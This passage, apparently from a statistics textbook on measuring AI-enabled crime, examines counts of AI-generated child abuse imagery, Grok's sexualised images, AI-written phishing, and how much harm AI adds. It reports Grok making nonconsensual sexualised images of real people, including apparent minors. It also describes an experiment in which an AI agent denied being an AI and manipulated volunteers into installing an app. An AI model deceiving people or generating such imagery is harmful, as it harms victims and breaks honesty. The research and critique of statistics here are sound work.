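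The check is more useful for nudify sites, where it can rule out inflated figures. Suppose a headline claimed that the ten leading sites earned $1 billion a year. If a typical customer spent $40 a year, the sites would need 25 million paying customers. They get about 120 million visits a year, so they would need roughly one paying customer for every five visits, which is hard to believe when people can visit out of curiosity. At $12 million a year, they would need 300,000 customers, or one for every 400 visits.

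A survey could not easily confirm the 300,000. If 10,000 of them lived in a country of 50 million adults, a survey of 10,000 people would find two on average, and false answers would far outnumber those two.

The sites' revenue sets no upper limit on the number of fake nudes, because someone with a free app can make thousands without paying anyone. This is an important difference from the drug trade, where a heroin user has to get every gram from somebody.

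## Counting AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes

Revenue is a poor guide to the scale of synthetic abuse imagery, so most published figures are counts of reports, files or people. The longest-running American source is the CyberTipline, which the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) opened in 1998. US law requires online companies to report to it any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of on their services. The term covers images made with AI as well as photographs.

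### Reports, files, children and offenders

In a hypothetical case, a man makes 300 fake sexual images of two real children, and 50 other people each upload the whole set to an online service. The companies file 50 reports containing 15,000 files. Only 300 of those files are unique, they depict two children, and at least 51 people have broken the law. A headline could use any of these numbers to describe the scale of the crime.

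NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 21.3 million reports for the year, containing 61.8 million files. Among these, 13.9 million of the 29.4 million images and 7.3 million of the 26.3 million videos were unique. People share the same pictures for years, and images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over two decades. Counting unique files removes the copies, but an offender with AI can make many new pictures of one child, and each counts as a unique file.

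Children and offenders are much harder to count. By the end of 2025 NCMEC knew of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM, which excludes unidentified children. Some AI images depict no real child, so anyone counting children has to decide whether to include invented ones. Files also greatly outnumber people in deepfakes of adults. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that one large forum hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, about 11 per person.

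The number of reports also changes with the law. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as CSAM. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158% and trafficking by 323%, and NCMEC attributes both increases partly to the act.

### The 485,000 reports

In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline was about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 2025 reports, but the article did not explain what they contained. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the explanation came out six months later.

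According to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), Amazon scanned data it had gathered to train its AI models, removed suspected abuse material before training and reported it to NCMEC. The scans looked for matches with known images of real victims, and Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the 485,000 reports were therefore not evidence of AI-generated images. Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse images at all, because it deliberately set its scanner to flag doubtful matches and said this produced "a high percentage of false positives".

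The confusion began with the reporting form, which had one box labelled "Generative AI". Under NCMEC's technical instructions, ticking it means that a file is believed to contain AI-generated content. But Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had learned from interviews that companies ticked it for several reasons, including finding known abuse images in training data and receiving users' written requests for abuse imagery. The FBI's "AI Related" label has the same weakness.

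NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained neither the files nor their digital fingerprints, and that it had only just learned of the false positives. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the information needed to act on them. Meanwhile, the press release for a Senate bill had cited the *Times* article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate, so within weeks a real count with an ambiguous label had become a mythical number.

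Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM and that the volume of such reports was very low. The Amazon discovery doesn't prove that. Subtracting Amazon's reports leaves 105,000 for six months, more than the total for all of 2024. OpenAI sent 75,000 of those, and the total doesn't show what they were about. The 2024 figure may need a similar correction, because Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the box on all of them, everyone else sent only about 36,000.

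NCMEC's figures for the half-year differ from those in the *Times*. Its *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) gives 440,419 AI-related reports, up from 6,835 in the first half of 2024. This 64-fold rise can't be used to measure growth in AI-generated images because it includes Amazon's reports.

For the whole of 2025 the total reached 1.5 million. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks it down, with most categories given as minimums:

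| AI-related reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division, suspected CSAM in training data | 1.1 million |
| Other CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Users attempting to generate CSAM | 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |
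| AI mentioned, but its role unclear | 133,000 |

Without Amazon's reports, the categories add up to 330,000. Another copy of the page, NCMEC's *Generative AI*, gives the year's total as "More than 400,000", apparently because it leaves Amazon out. About 70,000 reports therefore seem to fit no category. Depending on which copy they used, a writer could claim that reports rose 22-fold or sixfold from 67,000 in 2024 to the 2025 total.

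NCMEC also publishes a total of 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM, which matches the sum of three rows in the table (145,000, 30,000 and 7,000). The 145,000 reports in the largest row include no text prompt, so they are weak evidence of what the user was trying to do. The clearest category has only about 7,000 reports, less than 1% of the 1.5 million.

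A better measure of the images themselves is the number of files that NCMEC's staff have labelled as AI-generated, which was more than 158,000 from 2023 to 2025. Companies marked just over 11,000 files that way in the same period, so if the staff are right, the companies missed at least nine in ten. But the staff's count also depends on which files they looked at and whether they could recognise AI images. Even if they had labelled all 158,000 in 2025, those files would have been only about 1% of the 14.6 million they labelled that year.

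### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets abuse imagery removed from the internet, assess each file. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives totals for 2025 and for 2024 and 2025 combined, so the 2024 figures for images can be calculated by subtraction.

| Realistic AI-generated CSAM | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
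|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos | 7,007 | 8,029 | up 15% |
| Images only | 6,994 | 4,586 | down 34% |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |

All four changes describe the same material. The title of the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the change in reports, while Desmarais's Euronews article *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) describes a 14% surge in imagery. Neither the IWF title nor the Euronews article mentions that still images fell by a third.

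The growth in videos is the most striking and the least stable, because the 2024 count was only 13. If analysts had found one more collection of 13 videos that year, the rise would have been 132-fold instead of 265-fold. The increase from almost no videos to thousands is still a real change in what analysts saw, but giving the two counts is clearer than giving the ratio.

The AI share of abuse imagery also depends on the unit counted. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts AI-generated images at 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025. AI-generated videos made up 5.4% of abuse videos (3,443 of the 63,682 in the IWF's annual report). Only 0.16% of the 311,610 reports that analysts confirmed contained AI imagery.

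These units differ because of how the charity keeps its records. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that one report may lead to a webpage with thousands of images, and that changing a single pixel creates a new image with its own digital fingerprint. Assessors record the age and sex of each child in an ordinary image, but not in videos or collages, partly to spare themselves repeated viewing. The same child can also appear in many images, so none of the figures is a count of children.

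According to Desmarais, analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is AI-generated, or if its creator gave information about using AI. They put all other images in the ordinary count. The 1% is therefore the share for which analysts had evidence of AI, and the remaining 99% may include AI-generated images they did not identify.

The obvious mistakes are also disappearing. Analysts used to recognise many synthetic images by an overly polished look, but in 2025 they found that many were now grainy and badly lit, like ordinary snapshots. British law makes counting harder still, because it treats an AI image as a photograph only if it is realistic enough to pass for one. The charity records cartoons and other unrealistic images separately, so its main count covers images that look like photographs but still come with some sign that they aren't.

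Better software could therefore make the count fall while the number of AI images rises. This may explain part of the 34% drop in still images. The charity's analysts also suggest that producers moved from images to video, and the count depends on where analysts searched and what the public reported. The charity's 17 analysts cannot look behind paywalls or in encrypted services, and it says it has "a partial view". Its figures show that at least 8,029 such files existed where it looked, but they can't be used to estimate the total across the internet.

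### Sampling Grok's pictures

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress or sexualise people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so researchers could sample from a known total, which they can almost never do for synthetic abuse imagery.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results. The group classed 12,995 images as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaling up is simple:

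101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505%

0.505% × 4.62 million = about 23,300 sexualised images of children

The interval formula from the first section gives the sampling error:

0.505% ± 1.96 × √(0.00505 × 0.99495 ÷ 20,000) = 0.41% to 0.60%

That is 18,800 to 27,900 images, or about 19% either way. For all sexualised images, the same sample gives 2.97 million to 3.03 million, about 1% either way. When a category is rare, the relative error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of cases found, however large the sample. With a sample of 1,000, CCDH would have expected five images of children and an error of nearly 90%.

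CCDH published the estimate as 23,338, which looks more precise than 101 images can support. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, repeats it as Grok making a sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds, but the uncertainty range is 34 to 51 seconds.

Classification errors add to the uncertainty from sampling. An AI model classified the images with an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. That overall score doesn't show how well the model did on a category as rare as 1 in 200. Researchers then checked the flagged images of children by hand and kept only those that clearly showed minors. This removes false alarms but can't recover children the model missed, so the figure is more likely to be too low than too high under CCDH's definition.

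That definition is broad. Conger and colleagues report that CCDH counted pictures of anyone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as swimwear, along with some other sexual effects. It counted them whether or not the person was real or had consented. Musk helped start the craze by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, which would have met the definition. Some pictures in the child category may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, so the 23,300 should not be added to a hotline's total.

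Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for *The New York Times*. They used an analytics company's count of 4.4 million images for 31 December to 8 January, and ran two AI models on 525,000 images posted from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content. People checked a selection. At least 41% of the images were sexualised pictures of women, which makes 1.8 million of the 4.4 million.

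If the 525,000 images were a random sample, the sampling error on the 41% would be about 0.1 percentage points, too small to explain the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. Part of the gap arises because the newspaper counted only women. In another sample of 20,000 images, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53%, and 81% of those people looked like women. Applying that 81% to CCDH's 65% gives about 53%, which accounts for half the difference between 65% and 41%. The rest probably comes from the newspaper's more cautious models, and a little from the difference in dates. Both estimates are in the millions, and someone who needs a single figure should choose the one whose definition fits the question.

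AI Forensics, a European research group, reported that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's share for children, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The 2% includes 18-year-olds and, as worded, pictures that aren't sexual, and it relies on a model's estimates of people's ages.

Later samples gave much lower shares. X restricted the feature on 8 January and again the following week. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, 2026) sampled Grok's public conversations from 19 February to 27 March and counted only sexualised images of real people made without consent.

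| Study | Images from | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Real people sexualised without consent | About 3% |

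The two AI Forensics figures are based on the same description, so the drop of at least four fifths between them was probably real. The last row doesn't continue that trend, because its definition is different as well as its date. Applying the 65% to a whole year of Grok images would greatly overstate the total.

Fontana and colleagues also show how much human checking can change a model's count. Their model flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image, or 5.3%. Human annotation lowered the estimate to between 2.94% and 3.05%, roughly 1,500 conversations, a reduction of more than 40%. Sampling error alone would give a wider range than the published one, about 0.15 percentage points either way. A later section covers how to correct for detector errors.

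Missing images add more uncertainty than that. The model couldn't retrieve the pictures for another 1,436 conversations, possibly because users or X had deleted them, and people are more likely to delete abusive pictures than harmless ones. If all of those conversations had been abusive, the share would be about 5.7%. The sampling method may also have missed bursts of abuse. Each visit to Grok's page collected about 20 recent conversations no matter how busy the page was, so a conversation in a busy hour was less likely to be sampled.

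These studies cover only what Grok posted on X. When Conger and colleagues wrote, users could still generate sexual images privately through Grok's own app and website.

### Asking young people

Surveys can reach victims whose images never reached a hotline, provided the victims know the images exist. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child-safety organisation Thorn, reports on an online survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the autumn of 2024. Of these, 6% said that someone had used technology to create deepfake nudes of them, and 13% said they personally knew someone who had been targeted while under 18.

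The 6% covers a respondent's whole life rather than one year. Only 41% of respondents had heard the term "deepfake nudes", so Thorn defined it for them as realistic nude photos or videos of a real person made with technology, which could include older photo-editing software as well as AI. Six percent of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17 would be about 1.3 million, several thousand times the 275 identified victims known to NCMEC. Sampling error on the 6% is only about 1.3 points either way, so the important doubts are about who answered and how.

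Thorn recruited everyone under 18 through a parent or other caregiver, who had to consent. Teenagers whose parents refused, or who feared that a parent might see their answers, are probably missing from the survey or didn't disclose their experiences. Thorn itself expects under-reporting because of stigma and because some victims aren't ready to talk about what happened or don't know that a picture exists. It put a reassuring note before each sensitive question to encourage honest answers.

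Survey errors can also inflate the rate. It was highest, at 10%, among boys aged 13 and 14 and among women aged 18 to 20. The survey included only 146 boys aged 13 and 14, so the interval for them runs from 5% to 15%. These boys also reported improbably high use of adult dating apps: 15% had used Tinder, 12% Bumble, 11% Hinge and 9% Grindr, while girls of their age reported much less. Thorn says the overall app figures match its earlier surveys, and some boys may well lie about their age to join. But a few boys who clicked yes to everything would produce the same pattern. Thorn says the result for younger boys needs further investigation.

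The two Thorn figures can be checked against each other. If 6% of young people had been targets, victims were evenly spread and open about it, and each respondent knew 50 other young people, about 95% of respondents would know at least one victim. Only 13% did. For both figures to be right, respondents would have to hear about roughly one case in 20. Victims do hide such pictures, and cases cluster in particular schools, which would narrow the gap, but it is still wide enough to suggest that the 6% may include some false answers.

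UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, stated in *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had "disclosed" that someone had manipulated their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The household surveys behind this estimate covered about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, about 11,000 in all. Analysts then scaled up each country's rate using its child population and internet use.

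UNICEF added that the rate was 1 in 25 "in some countries". If that was the highest rate, at most about 440 children told an interviewer that this had happened to them, and the 1.2 million extrapolates from their answers to the whole population. Where 40 of 1,000 children said yes, the 95% confidence interval is 2.8% to 5.2%. Where the rate was lower, false answers could make up much of it, as they can in any survey of a rare event. UNICEF's statement doesn't include the wording of the question, which matters because a child may not know whether a picture of them came from AI, simple editing or a real photograph. Some victims don't know that such images of them exist, which supports UNICEF's "at least", but false answers could still put the true figure below 1.2 million.

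Later publications repeated the estimate without its qualifications. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) turned "in some countries" into a general rate of one in every 25 children. At that rate, 1.2 million victims would mean the 11 countries had only 30 million internet-using children of that age in total. UNICEF itself later wrote, in *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents*, that AI "was used" to make fake sexual images of at least 1.2 million children, which presents children's answers as established fact.

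Thorn's 6% is a lifetime figure, while UNICEF's 1 in 25 covers a single year. The surveys also covered different ages in different countries, so the two figures can't be compared directly. A researcher who wants to measure a trend would have to repeat one of the surveys with the same questions.

### What outsiders cannot check

An outsider who doubts a fraud statistic can often ask for the data, but the law prevents this with CSAM. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* notes that US federal law bars producing, distributing and possessing it. In Britain the ban also covers cartoon-style images. A criminologist can't download a thousand of the IWF's images to see how many are synthetic, or reclassify NCMEC's files under a different definition. These laws protect the children in the pictures, and researchers have to design their work around them.

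Platforms can obstruct research on lawful material too. X blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's study of sexual deepfakes, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over how it had collected data from X. A court dismissed the case, but his appeal was still pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate.

Hotline staff can view the material lawfully, so they could run an audit that outside statisticians design and check without seeing any images:

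1. The hotline draws a random sample of the images it confirmed that year, whatever their original labels.
2. Police supply test images whose origin they have established through investigations, some photographic and some synthetic, and the hotline mixes them in.
3. Two assessors, who don't know the earlier labels, separately mark each image as AI-generated, photographic or impossible to tell.
4. The hotline publishes the counts, how often the assessors agreed, and how many of the test images they got wrong.

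In an invented example, assessors re-examine 3,000 of the IWF's 449,298 images and judge 45 to be AI-generated. That is 1.5%, which implies about 6,700 AI-generated images in the full set, with a sampling interval of 4,800 to 8,700. The IWF's published count of 4,586 would then be too low, falling just below that interval. If the assessors also missed 40 of 100 AI-generated test images, the true number would probably be higher still.

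Much of what such an audit needs already exists. The IWF has a five-person quality assurance team that reports to a different director from the other assessors. In 2025 it also assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the British police database, and found that many weren't criminal or couldn't be confirmed to show a child. An outside audit would add a published error rate, which none of the hotline counts now has.

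Hotlines could also compare their lists of digital fingerprints without anyone looking at a picture. The overlap between NCMEC's list and the IWF's would allow a capture-recapture estimate of how many known AI images circulate where both could find them. The estimate would be rough. Changing one pixel defeats an exact match, which makes the total too high, while any sharing between the two lists makes it too low.

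The easiest improvement is to give the CyberTipline form separate boxes for an AI-generated file, an attempt to generate one, and a known image in training data. With these, Amazon could have shown in its first report that it was describing something other than AI-generated images. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun rebuilding its reporting systems to allow more detail, but that the work would take several years and companies would still decide what to enter. New boxes will also make later counts hard to compare with the series that began in 2023. If NCMEC keeps the old box alongside them for a year, analysts will be able to measure how much the change affects the counts.

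## Estimating how much of the harm is due to AI

Unlike hotline counts of AI-generated images, fraud statistics mostly mix crimes that involved AI with crimes that didn't. A government that wants to know what AI has changed therefore also needs to estimate the share of crimes that involved AI and how much harm AI added. Anyone who estimates only the share will blame AI for every loss in which it played a part, however small.

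### Correcting a detector's mistakes

Researchers can run a message through a detector, a program that judges whether a language model wrote it. Detectors wrongly flag some messages that people wrote, and they miss some that machines wrote. The share of messages that a detector flags follows the same formula as the share of survey respondents who say yes. Solving it for the true share gives:

true share = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

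Here *d* is the detection rate (the share of machine-written messages the detector catches) and *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of human-written messages it wrongly flags).

Suppose a detector flags 12% of a bank's scam emails and catches 80% of machine-written ones.

| False-positive rate | True share written by AI | Flagged emails that AI really wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | All |
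| 2% | 12.8% | 85% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 62% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 19% |
| 12% | 0% | None |

The true share could be between 0% and 15%, depending on how often the detector mistakes human writing for AI writing. If the formula gives a negative answer, the error rates must be wrong for these emails. If a company publishes the 12% without a false-positive rate, readers can learn almost nothing about AI from it.

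### AI's share of spam and business email fraud

Emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were almost certainly written by people, so researchers can use them to measure a detector's false-positive rate. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, using emails that Barracuda, an email-security company, had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They ran three detectors over hundreds of thousands of messages, and tested the detectors on the older mail and on machine-written emails that they generated themselves. All three showed AI use rising steadily after ChatGPT came out.

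Their most precise detector indicated that at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email compromise messages were AI-written in April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) suggests that the shares differ because a fraudster who poses as a supplier to get one wire transfer needs precision, while a spammer needs volume.

A detector's false-positive rate from 2022 may not hold in 2025, because people who read a lot of chatbot prose may begin to write like it and grammar checkers smooth out human emails. Suppose a detector catches every machine-written email and flags 51% of spam and 14% of business email fraud, but its false-positive rate has risen unnoticed from zero to 5%. The true shares would be 48% and 9.5%, so correcting the error would barely change the spam figure but would cut the one for business email fraud by a third.

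AI-written emails that detectors miss push the estimates down. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes detecting text from an unknown model as a largely unsolved problem, and offenders don't disclose which model they used. A detector that performs well on emails its developers generated may do worse on real ones. Hao and colleagues treat their figures as minimums, which is reasonable for spam but a little less safe for business email fraud.

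The 51% is also a share of messages, and one spammer can send many. Barracuda found signs that attackers use AI to produce reworded versions of the same email. If one campaign sends 1,000 such versions and nine others each send 100 human-written emails, AI wrote 53% of the emails but was used in only one of the ten campaigns. TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* has a headline saying that AI generates "almost all of your junk mail", which this evidence does not support.

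The FBI's AI label covered only 1.0% of reported losses from business email compromise in 2025. The gap between 1% and 14% might mean that victims rarely notice machine-written text or that machine-written emails rarely lead to a payment, but we can't tell which from the percentages. Most of the examples collected by LevelBlue, another email-security company, had poor sentence structure, which is consistent with the finding that people write most of these emails.

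### Auditing closed cases

Detectors work only on material that somebody kept. Investigators who have finished with a case often know far more. They may hold the offender's phone, chat logs, receipts for software and sometimes a confession. An audit would take these steps:

1. Draw a random sample from all the fraud cases that a police force or bank closed during the year, including the ones it gave up on.
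2. Have two people review each file separately under a written rule, and mark it as showing AI use, showing no AI use, or impossible to tell.
3. Publish all three counts and how often the reviewers agreed.

For example, reviewers might examine 400 case files and find AI use in 48, none in 152, and no way to tell in 200. AI was involved in at least 12% of these cases, and in 62% if it was involved in every unclear one. An analyst who assumes that the unclear cases resemble the others gets 48 ÷ 200 = 24%, but that assumption is doubtful because AI-written text leaves less evidence than a saved recording. The sampling error on the 12% is only about three points either way, so reading more files would help much less than investigating some of the 200 unclear cases further.

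The sample must include abandoned cases because solved ones are unrepresentative. Police are more likely to catch a local offender with the software still on his laptop than a gang abroad. If 50 cases account for most of the money, reviewers should read all 50 and a random sample of the rest, then report the AI share of cases and the AI share of losses separately.

### What incident databases collect

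Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute for an audit because their cases come mainly from the news. *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026), a study of 167 documented frauds from 2019 to 2025, found a sharp increase after 2022 and a shift from companies towards individual victims. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025 alone, so the 167 cases are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the total. The rise after 2022 could reflect more fraud, more journalists interested in AI, or both. The study also credits regulation in China with reducing exposure to AI fraud. That may be correct, but the data would look the same if fewer Chinese cases reached the press.

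News coverage also favours certain kinds of crime. A fake video of a company director is more likely to be reported than a scammer's use of a chatbot to tidy up his English, but people who have worked inside scam compounds describe both as routine and say they used chatbots every day. Compare the Cloud's *81% of AI Fraud Cases in 2025 Relied on Deepfakes* attributes the figure in its title to an analysis of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports.

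Some entries aren't incidents at all. AI Incident Database's *AI-Enabled Fraud Schemes Reportedly Increasing Consumer Harm and Challenging Detection* is a general story about a trend, filed under its own incident number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports automatically, and the results can be worse:

| Entry in the monitor | Losses it gives | What the figure covers |
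|---|---|---|
| OECD's *AI-Driven Crypto Scams Exploit Pig Butchering and Professional Networks* (2025) | At least $9.9 billion | All cryptocurrency scams that Chainalysis had traced |
| OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) | $14 billion | All cryptocurrency scams that Chainalysis had traced |
| OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) | $893 million in the US, £1.28 billion in the UK | National totals, the American one from the FBI's AI label |

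The machine-written summary of the $14 billion entry attributes the whole sum to impersonation scams using AI. Adding the first two entries would give $23.9 billion of "AI fraud", although nobody had measured how much of it involved AI. Adding individual American cases to the third entry would count some losses twice. Incident databases are good for learning that a kind of fraud exists and how it works, but they can't be used to estimate the share of fraud that involves AI, because they leave out crimes without AI.

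### How much would have happened anyway

Once there is an involved share, epidemiology offers a standard way to estimate the added part. Doctors use it to work out how many lung cancers smoking causes, since some smokers would have fallen ill anyway. The formula is:

AI-added share of harm = involved share × (1 − 1 ÷ relative risk)

The relative risk is the chance that an attempt succeeds with AI divided by the chance that it succeeds without it. If the relative risk is 1.8, then of every 18 people who fall for a scam that used AI, 10 would have fallen for it without AI. The other 8, or 44%, are due to AI.

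Suppose fraudsters send companies 100,000 emails, 14% of them written by AI. Human-written emails succeed 1% of the time and AI-written ones 1.8% of the time. The 86,000 human-written emails produce 860 victims and the 14,000 AI-written emails produce 252, for a total of 1,112. The involved share is 252 ÷ 1,112 = 22.7%. Without AI, the same 14,000 emails would have produced 140 victims, so AI added 112 of the 252, or 44%. The AI-added share is therefore 22.7% × 44% = 10%.

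For an estimate of the number of victims, the involved share has to be a share of victims. Using the 14% share of emails would give about 69 victims instead of 112. For an estimate in money, the involved share has to be a share of losses.

### What the phishing trials compared

Researchers can estimate the relative risk by sending harmless phishing emails (messages that trick people into clicking a link) and counting clicks. The largest comparison of personalised phishing emails, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), targeted 7,741 employees of a German university. For staff with a public profile, software searched the web for their email address, summarised what it found and wrote each person a tailored message. Other staff received a generic email written by a person or by AI. A researcher also wrote 100 personal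 emails by hand, taking seven minutes over each.

They reported that AI-personalised emails almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% to 10.0%. Most of the people who got a generic email had no public profile, however, so the two groups differed in more than the email. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have one, and about 6% of them clicked. On that fairer comparison the rate less than doubled. (The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered. Counting only delivered emails makes it 10.4%.)

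| Comparison | With AI | Without AI personalisation | Relative risk | Share due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI v. generic, all staff | 10.0% | 3.9% | 2.6 | 61% |
| Personalised by AI v. generic, staff with a public profile | 10.4% | About 5.9% | 1.8 | 43% |
| Generic by AI v. generic by a person | 3.7% | 4.1% | 0.9 | Below zero |
| Personalised by AI v. personalised by a person | 10.4% | 24.2% | 0.4 | Below zero |

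(The generic emails in the first two rows include some that AI wrote, so those rows measure what AI personalisation adds.)

The same trial therefore supports almost any estimate of AI's share of the harm, depending on what the offender would have done otherwise. An older experiment with 112 people, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), had the same pattern. Between 30% and 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 19% to 28% for an ordinary phishing email and 69% to 79% for one that people had designed using psychological rules.

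None of these results measure money lost. The university had told its staff to expect a phishing exercise, which would lower the click rates, and had switched off its spam filter for the emails, which would raise them. Czybik and colleagues used small open models that run on a single graphics card, and stronger models would probably have done better.

### Labour and the number of targets

The formula assumes that offenders would have approached the same people without AI. The romance-scam gang from the section on what to count shows what that misses. With software, the share of its targets who paid fell from 2% to 1%. The relative risk is 0.5, so the formula says that AI made victims better off, although the gang reached five times as many people and took $60,000 more. A fuller calculation includes everything that AI might change:

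AI-added harm = (targets × success rate × average loss, with AI) − (targets × success rate × average loss, without AI)

This gives the right answer for the gang, but in real cases the second bracket has to be estimated.

The German trial provides real numbers for the work involved. The software wrote about 80 emails an hour on a graphics card that rents for around $2 an hour, at a total cost of about three cents an email. In 40 hours it could write 3,180 emails and get about 330 clicks. The number that AI added depends on the alternative:

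| What the offender would have done without AI | Clicks without AI | Clicks added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person writes personal emails for 40 hours | 83 | About 250 |
| Send a generic email to the same 3,180 people | 188 | About 140 |
| Nine people write personal emails to all 3,180 | 770 | None |

In the last row, AI saves the gang wages but adds no victims. Few criminals employ nine skilled writers, but the case is plausible for scam compounds, which hold thousands of workers who can't leave and can add labour at little cost.

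Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with such compounds, most of them trafficking survivors. The interviewees came through charities and survivor networks, so they aren't a random sample. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish and draft messages. They also said that the work wasn't yet fully automated, mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. The AI-involved share in these compounds may be close to 100%, but AI-added harm could be modest if the workers would otherwise have managed with scripts and translation software.

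Without AI, people making synthetic abuse imagery would usually have to edit photographs by hand. Few people have the skill or patience, so AI probably accounts for most of the pictures. X's restrictions on Grok in January 2026 provide a rough test. After X restricted Grok, the share of its images showing people in minimal attire fell sharply, but some users may have moved to Grok's own app or to nudify sites. The fall measures what one tool added on one platform, and the restrictions could have reduced the total amount of abuse imagery by much less.

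### The romance-scam experiment

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether software could build trust as well as a person. They told volunteers to expect a week of WhatsApp chats with two people, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was actually a language-model agent instructed to deny being an AI. It sent short messages with typos and delays, kept a summary of earlier days, and stayed offline at night. Both partners followed agendas based on scammers' playbooks, and on the seventh day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

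Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app that the AI recommended and 18% the one that the human recommended. That is almost certainly ten people and four. The relative risk is 2.5, which would make 60% of the successes due to AI. The usual approximate interval for a ratio is

relative risk × *e*^(±1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*))

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of successes and *n* is the number of people in each group. Here it runs from 0.9 to 6.8. (This treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different people, which is not quite right.) An effect of nothing at all is just inside the range, and so is a nearly sevenfold one. The difference in trust was clearer, with the AI scoring higher on the combined scale (p = 0.007, meaning that so large a gap would rarely arise by chance).

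The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. Real scammers have months of practice and often face beatings if they miss a quota. The human partner recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some people may have wanted more. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, so the experiment skipped the stage at which most strangers stop replying.

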